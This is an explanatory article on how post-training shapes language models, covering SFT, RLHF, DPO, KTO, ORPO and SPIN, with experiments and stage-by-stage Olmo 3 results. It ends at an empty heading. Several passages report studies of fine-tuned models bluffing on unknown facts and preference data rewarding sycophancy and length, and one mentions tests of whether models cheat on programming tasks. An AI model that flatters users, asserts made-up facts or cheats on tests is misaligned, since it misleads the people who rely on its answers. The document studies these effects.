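Demonstrations can also teach a model to do things it would not otherwise have done. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that they may do so if they are good enough. The letter puzzles that Li, Qiu and colleagues used are a likely example, since Qwen2.5-7B solved none of them until after SFT.

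If demonstrations mostly teach style, as the hypothesis holds, a weak model trained on a strong model's answers could come to sound like the strong model without becoming as accurate, a concern associated with Gudibande and colleagues (2023). Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples. A judge preferred the model's answers on 50.5% of prompts, up from 38.8%, but by the end of training its accuracy on a set of factual questions had fallen from 82.0% to 79.5%.

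### Facts the model does not know

An expert's demonstration may contain an answer the model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, give the example "Where is Benedict located?", to which the correct answer is Hubbard County. Google's base model PaLM 2-S guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. SFT on this example raises the probability of "Hubbard County". This could happen because the model memorizes the fact, or because it becomes more likely to name a specific place whenever someone asks about an obscure one. The second change would carry over to every question it can't answer. An honest reply from this model would have been "I don't know", but the expert knew the answer and had no reason to write that.

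Gekhman and colleagues tested what such examples do. They asked PaLM 2-S each question many times, with varied prompts, and labeled a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes, when performance on held-out questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it had become worse at answering other questions. A simple linear formula fits the results well:

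$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole dataset. With an even mix, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of about 40.6%, and learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%. The loss was larger after 50 passes on unknown facts alone, when the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning.

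Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer models and asked what causes it. In their main experiment, accuracy on well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. If the model were simply learning to assert things it doesn't know, any unknown fact should cause this drop. To test this, they invented places and assigned them to countries, giving some realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. Training on a million invented facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on those with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. They conclude that the main cause is interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there.

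This explanation suggests keeping the model's predictions from drifting while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model close to a copy saved early in training. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. Updating only the attention layers (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

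The interference result doesn't settle whether SFT teaches models to bluff, because Kaplan and colleagues counted errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, and bluffing concerns questions it never could answer. For those questions, the evidence suggests that SFT can teach bluffing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way their training data answered unfamiliar examples. If that data always gave a confident answer, the model would too.

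Becker and colleagues tested this on ordinary demonstrations. They split each OpenAssistant reply into separate claims and used repeated questions to check whether Qwen3-4B could recall each one. About a fifth of the factual claims failed the check. They built three training sets with the same prompts and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which factual claims the other 1,777 replies contained. They then asked the model trained on each set for biographies of 500 people.

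| Factual claims in training that the base model knew | Refusals, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on familiar facts refused often. This is good evidence that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer whether or not a fact is familiar, although the replies also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained. Training on a half-unfamiliar set of facts did nearly as much damage as training on an entirely unfamiliar one.

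The model improved mostly by becoming more cautious. When Becker and colleagues removed the unknown claims from the whole dataset in their main experiment, the model's refusals rose from 4 to 252. Nearly all the new refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up. But the number of correct claims also fell by half, and the model refused some harmless requests, including creative writing. Training on the base model's own answers instead didn't reduce false claims at all, because those answers also contained errors.

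### Who writes demonstrations now

People wrote every InstructGPT demonstration, but models now write many of the demonstrations used to train other models. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated the answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, describe a project that used reasoning and replies from Claude Opus to train Qwen3-32B to follow a written philosophy. They also find that training on text from another model can damage the trained model's abilities.

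Crowd-sourced collections such as OpenAssistant still contain human writing, though Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite even those replies. Developers often keep their data private, so it is harder to tell how much experts still write for commercial models. Alibaba, for example, has not released the data mixture for its own fine-tuned version of Qwen3. Experts are presumably most useful where no existing model can write a good answer.

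Demonstrations seem to shape a model's conduct more than many researchers expected. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026), Engels and colleagues applied SFT, but no reinforcement learning, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The resulting models scored very similarly to the released ones on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, opportunities to cheat on a programming task, and 50,000 real user prompts. Engels and colleagues had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. De la Fuente and Conmy cite the result alongside a similar one from *Value Drifts*, but Conmy also worked on the Gemini study, so the citation isn't independent support.

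Part of the good behavior seen after fine-tuning comes from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining text showed AI systems behaving well. Models trained on more of this text behaved better, and the difference persisted through SFT and DPO.

The effect of demonstrations also depends on which model writes them. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes expresses doubt that the year is 2026. In the study of SFT filters, Engels and Nanda trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts. The doubt persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, and largely disappeared when the answers were Olmo 3's own. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo 3's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts and their answers had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini answers were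 evidently enough to pass the habit on, even though none of them mentioned a date.

Useful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Engels and Nanda suggest that developers could instill a behavior in one model, for instance by reinforcement learning, and then transfer it to later models through SFT. Such a student would be trained only on demonstrations but would still benefit from the rewards that shaped its teacher. The Gemini result may therefore be weaker evidence than it first appears of what demonstrations achieve without judgments.

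## How preference pairs and binary labels change the training signal

To train a model on judgments, developers have to turn "this reply is better" into a quantity that training can raise or lower. Most methods for preference pairs use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

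$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the reply with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so preference pairs alone can't show whether both replies are good or both are bad.

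Some patterns of judgment don't fit any set of rewards. Suppose one person ranks the wine-stain remedies, from best to worst, as soaking, blotting, salt, a second as blotting, salt, soaking, and a third as salt, soaking, blotting. A majority then prefers soaking to blotting, blotting to salt, and salt to soaking. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that disagreements among raters often produce such cycles.

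### From a reward model to DPO

In RLHF, developers usually build the reward model from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They train it to give the better reply $y_w$ a higher reward than the worse reply $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

They then train the language model to maximize its expected reward minus a KL penalty:

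$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference model. The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The four replies to the wine question start at 50% for the dry cleaner, 30% for bleach with ammonia, 15% for the cold soak and 5% for blotting. If their rewards are 0, −2, 1 and 2, in that order, and $\beta = 1$, the best policy recommends blotting 28% of the time and bleach with ammonia 3% of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises blotting to 63%.

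With only four replies, this is easy to work out by hand. For a real prompt, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute, so RLHF approaches the best policy gradually by sampling replies, scoring them and adjusting the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

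$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

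DPO therefore fits a reward model in which a reply's reward depends on how much more probable training has made it. Each update takes the SFT update on the better reply, subtracts the SFT update on the worse one, and multiplies the result by $\beta$ and a weight. The weight starts at one half, falls toward zero as the better reply's implied reward rises above the worse one's, and rises toward 1 if it drops below. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, the model can degenerate.

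Because DPO measures change from the reference model, it can fit the labels and still leave the worse reply more probable. Suppose 60% of judges prefer blotting to bleach and 40% prefer bleach, but the model starts out six times as likely to recommend bleach. The DPO loss is lowest when training multiplies the ratio of blotting to bleach by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, bleach is still four times as likely as blotting after training. With $\beta = 0.1$, blotting ends up nearly ten times as likely as bleach. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition under which the minority's choice ends up more probable.

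### A loss for thumbs up and thumbs down

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for labels on single replies. It takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and that they are more sensitive to losses. The KTO loss for one labeled reply is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\right] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\right] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

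The implied reward, $r_\theta = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, is the same log ratio that DPO uses.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, which Karouzos and colleagues write as an average over prompts. A good reply counts as a gain only if its implied reward exceeds $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this discourages the model from raising the probability of a good reply by shifting its behavior everywhere, because $z_0$ would rise too and the loss would hardly improve. Sampling from the model to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with a reply to a different prompt.

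KTO weights good labels by $\lambda_D$ and bad labels by $\lambda_U$. When there are ten bad labels for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good label 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. They suggest putting more weight on bad labels for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion, even though it is named after Kahneman and Tversky. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people value text.

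KTO gives little weight to labels that conflict strongly with what the model has learned, while DPO gives them nearly full weight. Suppose a reply has a good label, but training has so far made it much less probable, so that $\beta(r_\theta - z_0) = -4$. KTO's update is then about 7% of its maximum size. For a pair that the model ranks wrongly by the same margin, DPO's weight is 98% of its maximum. KTO's smaller update helps if someone clicked the wrong button, but it hurts if the label is correct and the example is hard to learn.

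Developers can also combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, adds the ordinary SFT loss on the better reply to a term that compares the two replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

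Here $P$ is the reply's probability, adjusted for its length. ORPO needs no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed it after fine-tuning a small model on only the better replies from a set of preference pairs. The worse replies also became more probable, because they resembled the better ones and the SFT loss did not penalize them.

### The four replies again

In the earlier example, one SFT step on the blotting reply lowered the scores of the other three in proportion to their probabilities. The table shows the first step of DPO on the pair "blotting is better than bleach" and the first step of KTO on the label "bleach is bad". As before, each reply has its own score and the step size is 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda_U$ are also 1.

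| Reply | Probability before | Change in score, DPO | Probability after DPO | Change in score, KTO | Probability after KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry cleaner | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 | +0.13 | 0.55 |
| Bleach with ammonia | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Cold soak | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 | +0.04 | 0.15 |
| Blotting | 0.05 | +0.50 | 0.09 | +0.01 | 0.05 |

DPO raises the score of the blotting reply, lowers the score of the bleach reply by the same amount, and leaves the other two scores alone. The cold soak, a good reply that the expert happened not to write, no longer loses score. But the dry cleaner reply gains slightly more probability than blotting does, because it was ten times as likely to begin with and the probability that bleach loses is spread across the other replies.

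KTO lowers the probability of the bleach reply, and about 97% of what it loses goes to the dry cleaner reply, which was already the most likely. The blotting reply even becomes very slightly less likely. The label marks a reply to avoid but doesn't indicate what to recommend instead.

Labeling the blotting reply as good would have the same effect as a demonstration, at a quarter of the strength. Adding that update to the one for the bad label gives exactly the DPO update at half the size, so splitting a pair into two labels doesn't change the direction of the first step. The methods diverge later because their weights change differently as the model learns. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate for KTO that is two to ten times the best rate for DPO.

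In real networks, replies share parameters. If the better reply is "Soak it in cold water" and the worse one is "Soak it in hot water", making the second less likely can also make the first less likely. The DPO loss still falls as long as the worse reply loses probability faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and says that it isn't always harmful. But it also reports that when the two replies were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

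Pushing down a reply that the model almost never gives can also do harm. The reply has hardly any probability left to lose, but the push on its score is still close to full strength. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a resulting "squeezing effect", in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely while most others become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) addresses this by weakening the push only when the rejected reply is already very improbable.

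### Is judging easier than writing?

A model trained with SFT learns the experts' errors along with their good advice. Two remedies are to have experts write only correct answers and to have people judge the model's answers. The argument for judgments is that they are easier to make than demonstrations are to write, they apply to mistakes the model actually makes, and a rejected reply helps show where acceptable answers end, which no demonstration can do.

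Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Many people who couldn't explain how to remove a wine stain can tell which of two shirts came out clean, and a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty a generation–verification gap.

Swamy and colleagues used this gap to explain why methods that use a reward model to judge fresh samples usually do better in practice than direct training on the preference pairs. The result is puzzling because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from those pairs, and sampling more replies from the language model adds no information about them. They prove that RLHF and direct training should reach the same result if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training is perfect.

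To study this, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO in every case so that no difference could come from the optimizer. They trained one version directly on the human preference pairs. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and trained on the best and worst. The second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the advantage stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

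Their explanation is that a rule for recognizing a good summary is simpler than a rule for writing one, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under a simple rule. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the language model.

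If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing, and two tests of such cases found little or no advantage. With summaries of only two words, the extra round of sampling and ranking improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. It gave no improvement when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. Judging by ROUGE-L requires the human summary, and a model that had it could simply output it. The experiments suggest that a reward model and fresh samples are worth using only on tasks where a good answer is easier to recognize than to write. They don't show that judgments are better than demonstrations, because they compare two ways of using the same judgments.

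A model that can recognize correct answers can't necessarily produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model with the DPO-style loss on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, its implied reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model couldn't produce a single correct route. Training had raised the probability of correct routes relative to incorrect ones without making them likely.

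This result challenges an explanation based on the generation–verification gap. Researchers had suggested that DPO's implied rewards are often less accurate than a separate reward model's because the language model has to learn to write as well as judge. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the implied rewards' reliance on particular words. They trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, then paraphrased the replies. The separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implied rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

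Human judges need knowledge too. Anyone can see that a shirt is still stained, but a judge who doesn't know that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas might prefer a reply that recommends it because the reply sounds thorough.

### Whose mistakes the judges see

In the standard procedure, the SFT model writes both replies in each pair. If the model tends to recommend bleach, judges will see that advice and can reject it. An expert writing demonstrations would have no reason to mention bleach.

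Developers often reuse public datasets of replies from other models instead of collecting new pairs from the model they are training. The pairs are then off-policy, as demonstrations usually are, and may not include the model's own mistakes. When the model that wrote the replies is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the better replies, which reduces the mismatch between the two models.

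Pairs can be useful even if the trained model would never have written either reply. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered a public preference dataset to keep only replies from models weaker than Llama 3. SFT on the better replies lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs instead raised it slightly, to 64.5.

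They then applied the idea to the SFT version of the open model Tülu 3, using pairs of replies written by a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They treated the larger model's reply as better without having anyone judge the pair. The resulting model performed as well as the released Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to write the replies and spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o judgments to rank them. This supports the claim that comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, but weakens the claim that comparisons work by correcting the model's own mistakes.

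### A boundary or a direction

Geng and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that shows what information a pair provides. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer, on replies with two or three headings.

| Training | Headings per answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings better than two | 81.1 |
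| DPO, two headings better than three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both replies with three headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward three headings. DPO pushed it toward more headings, and it kept adding them until almost every word was a heading. In this case, the rejected reply didn't act as a boundary, because the pair showed only that more headings were better and not how many to use.

Rejected replies are more informative when they are nearly right. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained one part of a model on wrong answers and subtracted its log-likelihoods from those of another part. The combined model became very good at identifying plausible wrong answers, even though the part trained on wrong answers was never fine-tuned on a correct one. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), training on wrong solutions with coherent reasoning improved results on seven benchmarks,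 while less carefully chosen wrong answers often produced a worse model than reinforcement learning without them.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the better replies limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the worse replies worse adds little once the two differ enough. Geng and colleagues' results suggest a looser limit, since their model improved after training on replies weaker than its own. They also found that the result depends mainly on the quality gap between the two replies, as long as the better one isn't much worse than the model's own.

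### Length and flattery

Preference pairs don't record why a judge preferred a reply. If people choose longer replies because those replies tend to contain more facts, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies five such biases in preference models: length, elaborate structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness.

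SFT also copies the length of the experts' replies, but it doesn't train the model to exceed it. The experiment with headings suggests that a slight preference for longer replies could make a model's replies much longer than any the judges saw, unless the KL penalty prevents this.

There is less evidence that human judges reward flattery indiscriminately. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly replies in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. Judges chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This preference was often strongest where the user was right.

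When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the reply they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values. The choice of annotators and their understanding of the task seem to matter more than any general human preference for agreement. Even sound judgments could teach a model to agree without checking the user's claim, because agreement is rewarded either way when most users in the dataset are right.

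Language-model judges can add bias through their grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to favor flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained Llama 3.2 3B against rubrics that emphasized or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with rubrics that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often.

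## Demonstrations and judgments compared on familiar prompts

Contractors preferred the InstructGPT model trained with RLHF to the SFT model, but the RLHF model had also received more data and training. A fairer comparison starts both methods from the same model, trains on the same data, and tests on prompts like those in training.

### One dataset, seven models

Ethayarajh and colleagues came close to this in their 2024 experiments with KTO. They trained four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion, on a mixture of three public preference datasets. They took the SFT demonstrations from the better replies in the pairs, so preference training mainly added the worse replies. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to test prompts with the replies that SFT would have used as targets. People wrote many of those replies, so a win rate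 of 50% is hard to reach.

Preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two larger Llama models did benefit, reaching a win rate of at least 50% with DPO. The runs used the same base models and data, but SFT followed by DPO used more compute because it trains the model twice. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect larger gains from stronger base models, or from demonstrations that overlap less with the preference data.

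After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every model size, even though it treated each pair as two unrelated labels. In a separate test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained an SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written replies rated by GPT-4. DPO hardly changed the model's benchmark scores, but KTO raised some of them a lot.

| Training after SFT | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
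| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 57.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one reply per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| KTO with a DPO-shaped curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |

The run in the last row kept KTO's labels and changed only the curve that turns the implied reward into a loss, giving it the shape DPO uses. Most of the gain disappeared. KTO and DPO used the same replies, so KTO's advantage here seems to come from the loss function.

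KTO can also work with very few good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good replies from Llama-7B's training data, gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad reply, and still got a better model than with DPO. But they ran this test only on Llama-7B, a size at which DPO had added almost nothing to SFT, so KTO needed only a small gain over SFT to beat it. With Mistral-7B trained on OpenAssistant, KTO had a win rate of 63.1% using one reply per prompt, which was 72% less data, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. The margin of error on each win rate is about 4 points.

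### Can preference training replace SFT?

The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. DPO always worked best after SFT. Models trained with DPO alone rambled and made up entire conversations, and their replies became much longer. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO may avoid this because it keeps the length of replies roughly constant.

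Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from a model with SFT, a model without it, and an instruction-tuned model. The methods often came close to their best performance with only part of the training data. They improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning. Starting from the instruction-tuned model made answers more truthful.

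The starting model can matter more than the choice between demonstrations and judgments. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried to build a statistics specialist from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. When they started from the base model, it never learned to reason meaningfully about statistics, even after extensive instruction tuning, SFT and preference training. The same kinds of training worked when they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version. Presumably Meta's post-training had taught the model things that a small project couldn't teach it.

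### What each stage added to Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after each stage of post-training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Think models write out long reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both types went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL), mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

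| Test | Think 7B: SFT | + DPO | + RL | Instruct 32B: SFT | + DPO | + RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Obeying explicit constraints (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
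| Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO helped with mathematics, programming and chat, but it changed the IFEval score by at most 2 points in each of the four models for which Ettinger and colleagues give stage-by-stage results. Demonstrations had a much larger effect. In a small experiment on an older Olmo model, adding up to 100,000 demonstrations of following precise instructions raised the score from 35.7% to 70.4%.

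The published scores show how much the type of demonstration matters. After SFT on demonstrations that include long reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 57.6% on the 2025 AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model needed all three stages to reach 57.9%. The scores begin with the SFT model, so they don't show how much SFT added.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that smaller models gain almost nothing from preference training, but this doesn't hold for Olmo 3. DPO raised the chat win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model from 21.8% to 43.3%. But DPO supplied new text as well as comparisons, because a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote many of the better replies.

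Some of the Instruct models' gains in mathematics may also come from longer answers. The better replies in such pairs tend to be longer, and training on the pairs makes the model write more. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between paired replies for chat prompts but not for mathematics, where they note that longer answers raise scores.

They also tested whether doing DPO before RL improved results. On ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and RL, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three. Each figure comes from a single run. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

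Developers of newer open models still use these stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and RL in the same order, and the model's developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

### Using the model's own replies as the rejected ones

Preference training could outperform SFT because judgments contain extra information or because its loss function makes better use of the same information. Ethayarajh and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation when they tested conditional SFT. This method adds a token to each training reply to mark it as good or bad, trains on all the replies with an SFT loss, and then prompts the model with the "good" token. It therefore uses the same labels as preference training. In models with at least 13 billion parameters, it still did significantly worse than DPO and a simple form of reinforcement learning that gave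 good replies a reward of +1 and bad ones −1.

A more direct test is to use a preference loss with no judgments at all. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, did this with an algorithm called SPIN:

1. Start with a model that has already had SFT on the demonstrations, and freeze a copy of it.
2. Have the frozen copy write a reply to each prompt in the demonstrations.
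3. Pair each demonstration with the copy's reply, and label the demonstration as better.
4. Train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the frozen copy as the reference model.
5. Freeze a copy of the newly trained model and return to step 2.

One of their examples is a question about how people in Southampton commute. The demonstration says it has no current data but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The SFT model invented precise percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. SPIN labeled that reply as worse, and after one round of training the model answered the question without percentages. SFT on the same demonstration would not have targeted the invented figures directly.

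On average, however, SPIN's first step changes the scores in the same proportions as SFT's. In the wine example, where blotting is the demonstration, SPIN samples the reply to reject from the frozen copy, using the model's starting probabilities. With SPIN's constant $\lambda$ (which plays the role of DPO's $\beta$) set to 1, on average the first step lowers the scores of the dry cleaner, the bleach and the cold soak by 0.25, 0.15 and 0.075 and raises the score of blotting by 0.475, exactly half the changes from one step of SFT. The methods diverge later, because the rejected replies still come from the frozen copy after the model has changed, and because SPIN gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

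SPIN and SFT also have the same goal. Chen and colleagues show that if the experts' replies follow a distribution $p$, perfect training in round $t+1$ gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose experts recommend a cold soak 90% of the time and salt 10% of the time, while the model recommends each half the time. With $\lambda = 1$, one round of SPIN brings the model's rate of recommending a cold soak to 90%, as SFT would. With $\lambda = 2$, the rate reaches 75% after one round and 84% after two. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it overshoots to 99% in the first round. Once the model matches the experts, SPIN no longer changes it, so the demonstrations limit how good it can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

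SPIN improved a model for which more SFT did little. Chen and colleagues started from the SFT version of Zephyr and reused 50,000 prompts from its training data. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. A second and third pass of SFT over all 200,000 demonstrations added less than 1 point. They also compared SPIN with DPO, which started from the same model and used about 62,000 new pairs judged by GPT-4. SPIN matched DPO's average after one round and passed it after two.

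This suggests that a preference loss can help without preference data. But the six benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so they are weak evidence of whether people would prefer SPIN's replies. OpenAI's models generated the demonstrations, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human data.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

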